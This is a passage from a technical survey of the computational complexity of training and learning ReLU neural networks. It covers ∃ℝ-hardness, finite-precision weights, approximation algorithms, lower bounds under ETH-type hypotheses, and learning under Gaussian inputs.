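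$$\frac{3}{s_X}+\frac{3}{s_Y}=3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_Xs_Y=s_X+s_Y .$$

Since $X=s_X-1$ and $Y=s_Y-1$, this is the same as $XY=1$.

A small system shows how irrational weights arise. The equations $X+X=Y$ and $XY=1$ give $2X^2=1$, so $X=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$ and $Y=\sqrt2\approx1.414$. The levee for the second equation must have the steepnesses $1+1/\sqrt2$ and $1+\sqrt2$, and the shared bend lies $3(2-\sqrt2)\approx1.757$ from the first line. All the data points have rational coordinates and labels, but a network with the given number of units can fit them exactly only if some of its weights are irrational. Rounding those weights to more digits makes the error smaller.

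The number $\sqrt2$ has a short exact description as the positive solution of $x^2=2$, but larger systems can require much more complicated numbers. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that for every algebraic number, meaning a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, there is a data set that has an exact fit and for which the number can be calculated from the weights of any exact fit by ordinary arithmetic. If every solvable data set had a solution with a short description that a computer could check in polynomial time, the training problem would be in NP, and NP would equal ∃ℝ.

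The problem is hard even without wildly varying functions, because whenever the constructed data have an exact fit, they have one whose output changes by at most 25 per unit of distance. With only two different labels, however, the problem is in NP, because two labels lie on a line and a single output can represent them. Bertschinger and colleagues left open the complexity of networks with one input and several outputs.

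Abrahamsen and colleagues argue that ∃ℝ-completeness helps explain why researchers train networks with gradient descent instead of the solvers that work well for many NP-complete problems. This explanation is incomplete at best, because researchers also use gradient descent for one-output networks, whose training problem is in NP. ∃ℝ-complete problems can also have good practical methods. Bertschinger and colleagues mention that special heuristics work well in practice for the art gallery problem, which asks for the fewest guards who can together see all of a polygon. Abrahamsen and colleagues didn't know whether training stays this hard when a small error is acceptable, and they considered their theorem only an indication of practical difficulty.

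### Weights with a limited number of digits

Because computers store weights with finitely many digits, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask in *Why ReLU?* whether a network can reach the target error with rational weights whose total length is at most a fixed polynomial in the instance length. The data set that requires $1/\sqrt2$, for example, has an exact fit with real weights but not with rational ones.

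With this restriction, training a network with a fixed number of layers is in NP, because a computer can calculate the loss from the proposed weights in polynomial time. For networks whose depth may grow, the complexity depends on the hidden units. Training is NP-complete for ReLUs and other piecewise linear units, but #P-hard for units that compute a fixed polynomial of degree two or more, such as $z^2$. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. If such a problem were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

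The difference comes from how fast the numbers grow. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so 50 layers of squaring turn 2 into a number with about $10^{15}$ binary digits. Multiplying by a fixed weight adds only a few digits. After 50 layers that each multiply by 3, the result has 80 binary digits. Squaring units can also multiply two different numbers, since

$$\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)=xy .$$

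A deep network of such units can therefore carry out any sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications. Finding a given binary digit of the result is known to be #P-hard. Doron-Arad and Mossel add data points that force the weights to represent the sequence, and use a loss that depends on that digit.

The problem remains even if every intermediate value stays between $-1$ and 1, because a calculation that starts from a tiny fraction can accumulate digits after the decimal point. Calculating even a single digit of the gradient, which gradient descent uses to update a weight, is #P-hard for these networks, whereas exact gradients for ReLU networks can be computed in polynomial time.

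These results assume exact arithmetic. Real hardware rounds after every operation, so digits don't accumulate and the gradient calculation is fast for polynomial units too. The #P-hardness proof also needs many inputs or outputs and an unusual loss, although Doron-Arad and Mossel obtain a slightly weaker result for a standard loss. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about why engineers prefer ReLUs. It also does not classify smooth units such as the sigmoid.

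Fitting two-dimensional data exactly remains NP-hard even if the weights must be short rational numbers. The stripes in Froese and Hertrich's proof have slopes that are whole-number multiples of $1/(2m)$, so if the data have an exact fit, they also have one with short rational weights.

### Finding the smallest network

All these problems fix the number of hidden units in advance. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the problem of minimizing that number. Given a possibly deep ReLU network and a tolerance, the task is to find the fewest hidden units that a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate the given network's function within the tolerance. The error is an average over the whole input space, as in squared error, not the largest error at any point. Lee proved this problem NP-hard for every fixed input dimension,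 including $d=1$.

The reduction encodes a truth assignment in the binary digits of a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. For three variables, the assignment (true, false, true) corresponds to numbers that begin $0.101$ in binary. A steep ramp at $\tfrac12$ extracts the first digit $z$, and $2x-z$ moves the next digit into its place. The given network repeats these steps for each variable and then checks the clauses of a 3-SAT formula.

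For a satisfying assignment of $v$ variables, the network outputs 1 on an interval of width $2^{-(v+3)}$. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the output is zero apart from a bump that is smaller than the tolerance, and an approximation needs no hidden units. Otherwise it needs at least $d+2$, because a network with fewer cannot produce a non-zero function whose total size is finite. In one dimension, three units can do so. For example,

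$$\big[1-[-x]_+-[x-1]_+\big]_+$$

is 1 between 0 and 1 and falls to zero on both sides.

The input here is a network and not a list of data points, so this does not show that training on one-dimensional data is hard. Detecting an interval of width $2^{-(v+3)}$ with evenly spaced points would take about $2^{v+3}$ points, or $9\times10^{15}$ for 50 variables, and a reduction to training could not write down that many in polynomial time. The proof also depends little on the choice of a network size, because it is already hard to decide whether the given network's output is almost zero everywhere.

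### Fixed and free dimensions and numbers of units

The table shows what is known about training ReLU networks with one hidden layer. "Free" means that the number is part of the input and may grow. The last column lists questions that Froese and Hertrich left open in January 2024 and, for two outputs, one that Bertschinger and colleagues left open.

| Outputs | $d$ | $k$ | Perfect fit | Smallest squared error | Open question |
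|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | fixed | fixed | polynomial | polynomial | |
| one | fixed, at least 2 | free | NP-hard | NP-hard | FPT in $k$ for $d=2$? |
| one | free | 1 | polynomial | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in $d$ | |
| one | free | 2 or 3 | NP-hard | NP-hard | perfect fit FPT in $d$? |
| one | free | fixed, at least 4 | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in $d$ | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in $d$ | |
| one | free | free | NP-hard | NP-hard | |
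| two | fixed, at least 2 | free | ∃ℝ-complete | ∃ℝ-complete | complexity for $d=1$? |

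## Accepting a small error: from dimension to accuracy in the exponent

The lower bounds that put $d$ in the exponent of $n$ all concern exact minimisation. If an error slightly above the minimum is good enough, there are algorithms whose running time is polynomial in both $n$ and $d$, but exponential in the accuracy. Goel and colleagues ask for a network whose average squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ above the smallest possible. Their algorithm takes time

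$$2^{O(k^5/\varepsilon^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)\ \text{ on noisy data},\qquad 2^{O((k^3/\varepsilon)\log^3(k/\varepsilon))}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)\ \text{ on realizable data.}$$

### Why the weights must be bounded

Both results assume that every data point and every unit's weight vector has length at most 1, and that the labels lie between $-k$ and $k$. The units have no biases. Without these bounds, an additive error means little, because whether it is small depends on the scale of the labels.

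In the set-cover reduction for one ReLU, the total error is at most $t\eta^2$ if some $t$ subsets cover every element, and at least $(t+1)\eta^2$ if no $t$ subsets do. Multiplying the labels by $\sqrt n/\eta$ makes the difference in average error 1. A polynomial-time algorithm that allowed arbitrary weights and guaranteed $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ would therefore solve set cover, and P would equal NP. The rescaling fails if the weight vector can have length at most 1, because the unit cannot produce the larger outputs.

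### Training on a sample

The algorithm draws $m$ of the data points at random and trains on them with the enumeration method of Arora and colleagues, limiting every weight vector to length at most 1. For each of the $k$ units, it tries all $2^m$ divisions of the sample, including those no hyperplane can produce, so there are $2^{k(m+1)}$ combinations of divisions and output signs. If $m$ does not depend on the dimension $d$, then $d$ affects only the time needed to solve each convex problem.

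On noisy data, about $1000\,k^4/\varepsilon^2$ points are enough. With a sample of this size, it is likely that every network's average error on the sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of its average error on the full data. The network with the lowest error on the sample is then at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the optimal network on the full data, because its error may be $\varepsilon/2$ higher there than on the sample, and the optimal network's may be $\varepsilon/2$ lower.

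A small sample could mislead the algorithm if the networks were flexible enough to fit it by accident. One way to measure flexibility is to ask how well a function can match random signs $s_i=\pm1$. For a linear function with a weight vector of length at most 1, the best match is

$$\max_{\|w\|\le1}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\;=\;\frac1m\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m s_i x_i\Big\| .$$

The sum on the right is a random walk of $m$ steps, each of length at most 1. Its typical length is at most $\sqrt m$ in any dimension, so the match is at most about $1/\sqrt m$. Applying a ReLU at most doubles this, and adding up $k$ units gives at most $2k/\sqrt m$. Squaring the errors contributes another factor of order $k$, so sample errors and true errors differ by about $k^2/\sqrt m$, and $m$ must grow like $k^4/\varepsilon^2$. This is another reason to bound the weights, since weight vectors of length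 1000 could match random signs 1000 times as well.

On realizable data, a sample of about $k^2/\varepsilon$ points is enough, up to logarithmic factors, because the algorithm only has to recognise an error close to zero. Similarly, if 1% of the items in a batch are defective, a few hundred random items will almost certainly include a defective one, but distinguishing a 50% defect rate from 51% takes around 10,000 items.

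The same algorithm is also a proper learner, because the sample can come from an unknown distribution instead of a list of $n$ points.

### Comparing the running times

Suppose we want to train one ReLU without a bias on 1000 points in 20 dimensions, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Exact enumeration considers about $1.4\times10^{40}$ dichotomies. The approximate algorithm would try only $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ combinations if the constant in its exponent were 1. But the constant in the proof is about 1000, so the sample would need over 100,000 points, a hundred times as many as the data set has. With the proven constants, exact enumeration takes less computation here.

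Sampling takes less computation when both $n$ and $d$ are very large. A million points in 100,000 dimensions have about $10^{141{,}000}$ dichotomies. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 90% chance of success, sampling requires about 340,000 points, which can be divided in about $10^{102{,}000}$ ways. Neither computation is feasible, so the theorem helps explain where the difficulty lies but is not a practical method.

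A simpler approach works for low-dimensional data. A set of $(12/\varepsilon)^d$ weight vectors is enough to put one within $\varepsilon/4$ of every vector of length at most 1. Moving the weights of one ReLU by $\varepsilon/4$ changes its outputs by at most $\varepsilon/4$ and its squared errors by at most $\varepsilon$, so an algorithm only needs to test the vectors in the set. For each fixed $\varepsilon$, approximate training is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in $d$. Froese and colleagues had called for approximation algorithms of this kind after proving that exact training is W[1]-hard.

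The two results are compatible because the clique reduction works only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. When its weights are scaled down to length 1, the average errors for graphs with and without a clique differ by only about a fixed power of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of vertices. At that accuracy, the set contains $N^{O(d)}$ weight vectors, so the exponent again depends on the dimension.

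### Why noisy data need more time

Goel and colleagues also proved lower bounds whose dependence on $\varepsilon$ nearly matches that of their algorithms. The exponents differ between noisy and realizable data because a small change in an output changes the loss more when the output is already wrong.

Suppose an algorithm finds a network whose outputs are all within $\delta$ of the best network's. On realizable data, the best network's outputs equal the labels, so the squared errors are at most $\delta^2$, and $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon$ is accurate enough. On noisy data, the best network may be off by 1 at some point. A further error of $\delta$ can raise the squared error there from 1 to $(1+\delta)^2$, an increase of about $2\delta$, so $\delta$ has to be about $\varepsilon/2$. For one ReLU, an algorithm can reach accuracy $\delta$ in time roughly $2^{1/\delta^2}$ by projecting the data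 to about $1/\delta^2$ random dimensions and testing a finite set of weight vectors there. The exponent in the running time is therefore about $1/\varepsilon$ for realizable data and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for noisy data.

To prove that $1/\varepsilon^2$ is necessary, the reduction must construct data on which even the best ReLU is wrong by a constant amount at many points.

### One ReLU and dense subgraphs

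The reduction starts from the densest subgraph problem: given a graph with $N$ vertices, find $s$ of them with as many edges between them as possible. Goel and colleagues introduced the hypothesis that even a rough answer takes time exponential in $N$. More precisely, they hypothesised that for every constant $C$ there is a $c>0$ such that it takes time at least $2^{cN}$ to distinguish graphs in which some $s$ vertices have at least $\ell$ edges between them from graphs in which every set of $s$ vertices has fewer than $\ell/C$. They assumed this holds even if no vertex has more than a constant number of neighbours.

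Each vertex $v$ gets a weight $w_v$. The intended solution gives $1/\sqrt s$ to the $s$ chosen vertices and 0 to the rest, so the weight vector has length 1. Leaving out the extra coordinate that supplies the constants, the data express these conditions:

- $\big[w_v-\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt s}\big]_+=1$ for each vertex $v$
- $\tfrac12\big[w_u+w_v-\tfrac{1.75}{\sqrt s}\big]_+=1$ for each edge between $u$ and $v$.

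No ReLU with bounded weights comes close to satisfying most of them. For a small output $z$, the squared error is $(1-z)^2\approx1-2z$, so training amounts to maximizing the sum of the outputs.

The vertex conditions make the unit choose about $s$ vertices. If it spreads its weight equally over $t$ vertices, each gets $1/\sqrt t$, and their outputs add up to

$$t\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt t}-\frac{1}{2\sqrt s}\Big)=\sqrt t-\frac{t}{2\sqrt s},$$

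which is largest at $t=s$. The edge conditions then reward dense choices. An edge between two chosen vertices has an output of $\tfrac12(2-1.75)/\sqrt s=1/(8\sqrt s)$, and every other edge has an output of 0.

In the hard cases, $s$ and the number of edges are both proportional to $N$, so a dense choice lowers the average error by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ compared with a sparse one. Training with $\varepsilon$ of this size is enough to tell which kind of graph it is. Since $1/\varepsilon^2$ is then proportional to $N$, an algorithm that trains in time $2^{o(1/\varepsilon^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)$ would solve the subgraph problem in time $2^{o(N)}$, contradicting the hypothesis.

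The proof requires the algorithm to output a weight vector of length at most 1. Goel and colleagues left open whether a faster algorithm exists if it may output longer vectors and only has to do about as well as the best vector of length at most 1.

When they proposed the hypothesis, the main evidence for it was that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of algorithms, could not refute it. The subgraph question can be written as a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to $N$, so the later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted this hypothesis too, and the lower bound now needs a different premise.

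### Two or more ReLUs on realizable data

For realizable data and any fixed $k\ge2$, the corresponding theorem rules out time $2^{o(1/\varepsilon)}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d)$. It assumes Gap-ETH, which states that no algorithm running in time $2^{o(v)}$, where $v$ is the number of variables, can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Gap-ETH implies ETH, so the refutation of ETH in October 2026 also refutes Gap-ETH.

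The reduction is the one from hypergraph colouring, with smaller labels. The original solution gives every vertex a weight of 1 or $-2$ in each unit, so with $N$ vertices the weight vectors have length at least $\sqrt N$. Shrinking them to length 1 reduces the labels to about $1/\sqrt N$, so each violated condition adds only about $1/N$ to the total squared error.

A single hyperedge with only one colour would raise the average error by only about $1/N^2$, because the number of data points is also proportional to $N$. The proof would then rule out only running times of $2^{o(\sqrt{1/\varepsilon})}$. Under Gap-ETH, the proof can instead use hypergraphs that either have a valid colouring or have a constant fraction of hyperedges with only one colour under every colouring. In the second case, the average error rises by about $1/N$, so training with $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/N$ detects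 whether a valid colouring exists.

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks*, extended this hardness to online learning, where points arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. They assumed that some bounded network fits all the labels. For one ReLU, they found an efficient algorithm whose total squared error stays below a constant, regardless of the dimension $d$ or the number of points. For a fixed number of ReLUs, some algorithm keeps the total below a power of $\log d$, but it may be slow. Assuming Gap-ETH, no polynomial-time proper learner for two or more ReLUs can keep the total much below $d$.

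### Faster learning with polynomials

An improper learner can output a predictor that is not a ReLU. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) showed that one that outputs a polynomial can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best bounded ReLU in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}\,\mathrm{poly}(d)$, even on noisy data.

Between $-1$ and $1$, a polynomial of degree $O(1/\varepsilon)$ can stay within $\varepsilon$ of $\max(0,z)$. For instance,

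$$\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac12z+\tfrac12z^2$$

is never more than $\tfrac1{16}$ away from it. Substituting $w\cdot x$ for $z$ gives a polynomial in the $d$ inputs that is close to the ReLU at every data point. The learner can therefore look for the best polynomial of this degree instead of the best ReLU. Predictions are linear in a polynomial's coefficients, so this is a convex problem, and there is no need to guess where the unit is active.

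A polynomial of degree $g$ in $d$ variables has about $d^g$ coefficients, too many to write down when $g$ is large. The learner avoids this with a kernel method. Some best polynomial always has the form

$$\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_{j=0}^{g}(x\cdot x')^j ,$$

with one unknown $\alpha_i$ for each training point, and each value of $K$ is easy to compute. The factor $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ remains because the coefficients of the approximating polynomial can be that large, and larger coefficients require more training points.

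With $\varepsilon=1/\log d$, the improper algorithm takes polynomial time, while the proper one takes about $d^{O(\log d)}$. The densest-subgraph hypothesis implies that the running time of every proper algorithm must have an exponent proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. From this, Goel and colleagues obtained the first separation between proper and improper learning of a ReLU. If the hypothesis holds, finding a predictor that is nearly as accurate as the best ReLU is easier than finding a ReLU that is.

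For the separation, it is enough to assume that no algorithm solves the subgraph problem in time $2^{O(\sqrt N)}$, which is weaker than the full hypothesis. If a proper learner were as fast as the improper one, the reduction with $\varepsilon$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ would give such an algorithm. Refuting ETH does not by itself give an algorithm this fast.

The improper method also extends to $k$ ReLUs, in time $2^{O(\sqrt k/\varepsilon)}\,\mathrm{poly}(d)$, if the vector of output weights has length at most 1. But it too depends on bounded inputs. Points with coordinates 0 and 1 can have length $\sqrt d$, and on such data even an improper learner for one ReLU that runs in time $f(\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{poly}(d)$ would efficiently learn sparse parities with noise, a problem most theorists believe is intractable. In that problem, the label indicates whether an odd number of a few unknown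 coordinates are 1, except that some labels are wrong at random.

### Errors within a factor of the minimum

An additive guarantee is weak when the minimum error is small. If the best average error is 0.0001, an algorithm with $\varepsilon=0.01$ may return an error a hundred times as large. A multiplicative guarantee limits the error to some factor times the minimum, whatever the scale of the labels, so it makes sense for unbounded weights. For two or more ReLUs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP, because such an algorithm would have to recognise realizable data.

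For one ReLU, the method of Dey and colleagues guarantees a factor of $n/r$ after solving about $n^r$ convex problems. They also proved a better bound for data that a ReLU generates with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ in the labels. Under some conditions on the inputs, as $n$ grows, the factor is at most

$$\frac32+\frac{2+2\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\gamma},$$

where $\Delta^2$ is the variance of the true unit's weighted sum. This does not depend on $n$, and solving one convex problem is enough to achieve it. With $\Delta=1$, the factor is about 3.1 for $\gamma=1$ and 17.5 for $\gamma=0.1$. It grows as the noise shrinks, but the minimum error, $\gamma^2$, shrinks faster, so the guaranteed error still tends to zero.

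On arbitrary data, Goel and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of

$$(nd)^{1/(\log\log(nd))^{c}}$$

for some constant $c$. This is larger than any fixed power of $\log(nd)$ but smaller than any fixed power of $nd$. The set-cover reduction alone gives only a factor of about $\log(nd)$, because a simple greedy method approximates set cover that well.

The stronger result starts from circuits of AND and OR gates, where the problem is to make the output true with as few true inputs as possible. The reduction gives each wire a weight, intended to be 1 for true and 0 for false, and uses an extra weight $s$ that should equal a small number $\eta$. The data express the following conditions:

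- $[s]_+=\eta$, and $[s-w_i]_+=\eta$ for each input wire $i$
- $[w_j-w_{i_1}-w_{i_2}-\cdots]_+=0$ for an OR gate with inputs $i_1,i_2,\dots$ and output $j$
- $[w_j-w_i]_+=0$ for each input $i$ of an AND gate with output $j$
- $[w_o]_+=1$ for the circuit's output wire $o$.

Each true input violates one condition and adds $\eta^2$ to the error, and a correct evaluation of the circuit satisfies all the other conditions. The minimum total error is therefore exactly $\eta^2$ times the smallest number of true inputs, so approximating one within some factor approximates the other within the same factor. The gap between this bound and the factor $n/r$ is wide, and a factor of $\sqrt n$, for example, lies well inside it.

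*Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) showed that no polynomial-time learner, even an improper one, can get within any constant factor of the best loss for a single ReLU or sigmoid. The proof assumes that it is hard to prove that certain systems of XOR equations have no good solution. The paper also proves the result without this assumption for statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data. The polynomial method is consistent with this, because if the best loss were $1/d$, the method would need $\varepsilon$ of about $1/d$ to get within a constant factor, and its running time would be exponential in $d$.

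These results allow any distribution of inputs. Under mild conditions on the distribution, *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm that does achieve a constant factor, even if an adversary chooses the label noise.

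## Random inputs: when the dependence on dimension becomes polynomial

The hardness proofs choose the position of every data point. The clique reduction, for example, needs exact midpoints between points on circles, and many copies of each. Random data almost never contain such patterns, so theorists have also studied a model in which every coordinate of every input is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. An unknown network produces the labels:

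$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,[v_i\cdot x]_+ .$$

The hidden vectors $v_i$ have length 1, and there are no biases. The learner may be improper and can draw as many examples as it has time for. It must predict the labels of new inputs with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. For every constant $k$, this can be done in time polynomial in $d$.

### Finding the directions that matter

The network's output depends only on the projection of $x$ onto $W$, the space spanned by the hidden units' weight vectors. With two hidden units and 1000 inputs, $W$ is a plane in 1000-dimensional space. Knowing $W$ reduces the learning problem from $d$ inputs to $k$.

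Averages over Gaussian data can reveal this space. For a single ReLU, multiplying the label by the matrix $xx^\top-I$ and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[v\cdot x]_+\,(xx^\top-I)\big]=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,vv^\top\approx 0.4\,vv^\top .$$

To see why, we can rotate the coordinates so that $v$ is the first axis. The label then depends only on $x_1$. The average of $x_j^2-1$ is zero for every $j \neq 1$, and the mixed products $x_ix_j$ also average to zero. The only nonzero entry is the average of $[x_1]_+(x_1^2-1)$, which is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

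For a whole network, the average is $0.4\sum_i a_iv_iv_i^\top$. This matrix sends every vector perpendicular to $W$ to zero. If all the output weights $a_i$ are positive, its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span $W$.

With output weights of both signs, the terms can cancel. Since $|z|=[z]_++[-z]_+$, the function

$$f(x)=|x_1|+|x_2|-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|x_1+x_2|-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|x_1-x_2|$$

is a network of eight ReLUs. The two axes contribute the same matrix as the two diagonals, with the opposite sign, so the average is zero. Yet $f$ is about $-0.41$ at $(1,0)$ and $0.41$ halfway between the axes at the same distance from the origin.

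Polynomials of higher degree can detect such a function. The moment tensor of order $m$ is a table of $d^m$ numbers, each the average of the label times a polynomial of degree $m$ in the inputs. If these are Hermite polynomials, the tensor equals $c_m\sum_i a_i v_i^{\otimes m}$, where $v^{\otimes m}$ lists all products of $m$ coordinates of $v$. The constant $c_m$ is zero for odd $m$ above 1 and non-zero for even $m$. For the function $f$, the order-4 entry for $x_1$ alone is proportional to $1-\tfrac14-\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, so the terms no longer cancel completely. But $k$ ReLUs with alternating signs and directions evenly spaced in a plane can make all moments below order $k/2$ vanish.

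### Moments first, then a fit in few dimensions

Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, therefore use all orders up to $4k$. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate the moment tensors of orders 1 to $4k$ from random examples.
2. For each direction $u$, define $Q(u)$ by multiplying every tensor by $u$ along one of its indices and adding up the squared lengths of the results. This is a quadratic form, so it has eigenvectors.
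3. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
4. Project the inputs onto $V$, and fit a polynomial there. For a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$, its degree is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4/3}$.

With exact moments, $Q$ is zero in every direction perpendicular to $W$. Estimated moments have small errors, so $V$ may miss a direction of $W$ in which all moments up to order $4k$ are tiny. This would be a problem if higher moments, which the algorithm does not use to find $V$, could be large in that direction.

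A one-dimensional version shows why they cannot be. Let $M_t=a_1z_1^t+a_2z_2^t$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. Then

$$M_{t+2}=(z_1+z_2)\,M_{t+1}-z_1z_2\,M_t ,$$

so $M_0$ and $M_1$ determine all later values. If both are tiny, the later values grow at most in proportion to $t$. Diakonikolas and Kane prove a similar bound for tensors with any number of terms. They apply it to the difference between the network and its projection onto $V$, which has $2k$ terms. Only even orders matter, which is why they go up to $4k$.

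A tensor of order $4k$ has $d^{4k}$ entries, and the polynomial in step 4 has about $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$ coefficients. The total running time is $(dk/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial in $d$ for constant $k$, but the degree is high. With two hidden units and 1000 inputs, the tensor of order 8 has about $2.5\times10^{19}$ different entries.

The theorem assumes that the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 1. Without such a bound, a network could have large nonzero outputs on examples too rare for the learner to see. For example, the function $[u\cdot x]_++[v\cdot x]_+-[(u+v)\cdot x]_+$ is zero unless $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ have different signs. If $u$ and $v$ are nearly parallel, almost every example has label 0, no matter how large the other labels are.

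### Other algorithms and their running times

*Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gave the first algorithm with a fixed polynomial dependence on $d$. The algorithm keeps only the examples with large labels and measures the variance of their inputs in each direction. If the network's slope is bounded, a label can be large only when the projection of $x$ onto $W$ is long. The selected inputs therefore have an unusual variance in some direction of $W$ and the usual variance in all directions perpendicular to $W$. This works even for the function $f$, whose ordinary second moment is zero.

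One such step may find only one direction, and most of the proof is about finding the others. The algorithm then searches a fine grid of networks on the space it has found and outputs a ReLU network. It also works for networks with several hidden layers, but its running time is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

*Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2023) removed this exponential dependence for constant $k$. Its algorithm multiplies the moment tensors by a random direction until only matrices are left, and treats almost parallel hidden vectors as a single unit. Diakonikolas and Kane improved the exponent shortly afterwards.

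In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, solved the case of positive output weights in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ together. They choose a random direction $u$ and estimate the matrix

$$\sum_i a_i\,(v_i\cdot u)^{2p}\,v_iv_i^\top .$$

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ have equal output weights, with $v_1\cdot u=0.2$ and $v_2\cdot u=0.1$, then at $p=5$ the first vector counts $2^{10}=1024$ times as much as the second, and the main eigenvector is almost parallel to $v_1$. The terms cannot cancel because they are all positive. With ordinary random directions, the estimate would need more than polynomially many examples, so the algorithm uses random complex vectors, which keep the errors smaller. It then improves the rough directions in rounds and discards those that match no hidden vector.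 The output is a linear function plus at most $k$ absolute values.

Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, has a similar theorem that also allows arbitrary labels with bounded variance. For such labels, the excess error is at most about $k^3$ times the best a positive network can achieve, up to logarithms, plus $\varepsilon$. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the paper shares core techniques with theirs but lacks most proof details.

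| Algorithm | Output weights | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | any sign | $d^2\cdot 2^{O(k^5/\varepsilon^2+k^4)}$, up to logarithms |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | any sign | $(d/\varepsilon)^{k^{O(\log^2 k)}}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | any sign | $(dk/\varepsilon)^{O(k)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | positive | polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |

The first row is for one hidden layer and assumes that the product of the weight matrices' norms is bounded by a constant.

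### Algorithms that see only averages

For output weights of both signs, a large family of algorithms cannot avoid the exponent $k$. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm chooses a bounded function $h(x,y)$ and receives its average over the data distribution, with error up to a tolerance $\tau$. It has no access to individual examples. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm can query only functions of the form $y\cdot g(x)$. Estimating such an average to within $\tau$ from data takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples.

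Gradient descent on squared error is a CSQ algorithm if every step uses the average gradient. The derivative of $(\hat y-y)^2$ has two terms. One is $y$ multiplied by a function of the input, and the other doesn't contain $y$, so the learner can calculate its average without labels because it knows the input distribution.

In 2020 Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis proved that every CSQ algorithm for this learning problem has complexity $d^{\Omega(k)}$, so the exponent is at least a constant times $k$. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues proved a weaker bound that year. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a bound of this weaker kind, $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$, which also holds for sigmoids.

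Suppose the hidden network computes the cancelling function $f$ in an unknown plane of a 10,000-dimensional space. Two random planes are nearly perpendicular, with inner products of around 0.01 between their unit vectors. Since the first non-zero moment of $f$ has order 4, the correlation between its copies in the two planes is only about $0.01^4=10^{-8}$. A query function $g$ can correlate noticeably with only a few of many nearly uncorrelated functions, so the answer 0 is accurate enough for almost every plane and the learner finds out almost nothing. With $k$ ReLUs instead of eight, the correlation in $d$ dimensions is about $d^{-k/4}$.

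This bound does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. Both 2023 algorithms are CSQ algorithms, so the one by Diakonikolas and Kane is close to the best possible in that class. The 2020 algorithm is not a CSQ algorithm, because it selects examples by the size of their labels. On the functions in the lower bound, it reaches any accuracy that depends only on $k$ in time $g(k)$ times a polynomial in $d$, for some function $g$. The bound therefore applies only to CSQ algorithms, not to learning in general. It does not strictly cover stochastic gradient descent, which processes examples one at a time.

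The cancellations are also exceptional. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) considers functions that depend on the input only through a few directions, excluding degenerate cases. For these functions and Gaussian inputs, training a two-layer network one layer at a time with gradient descent makes the error vanish as $d$ grows, using about $d$ examples and $d^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

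### Pseudorandom labels

Theorists use cryptographic assumptions to rule out every polynomial-time learner, including improper ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that NP-hardness is difficult to apply here because a learner must succeed for every hidden function but needs to be accurate only on average over the inputs.

In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) start from a generator that stretches a secret seed of $r$ random bits to $r^s$ bits, for some $s>1$. The generator computes each output bit by applying the same rule to a constant number of seed bits, whose positions are public. They assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish the output from truly random bits.

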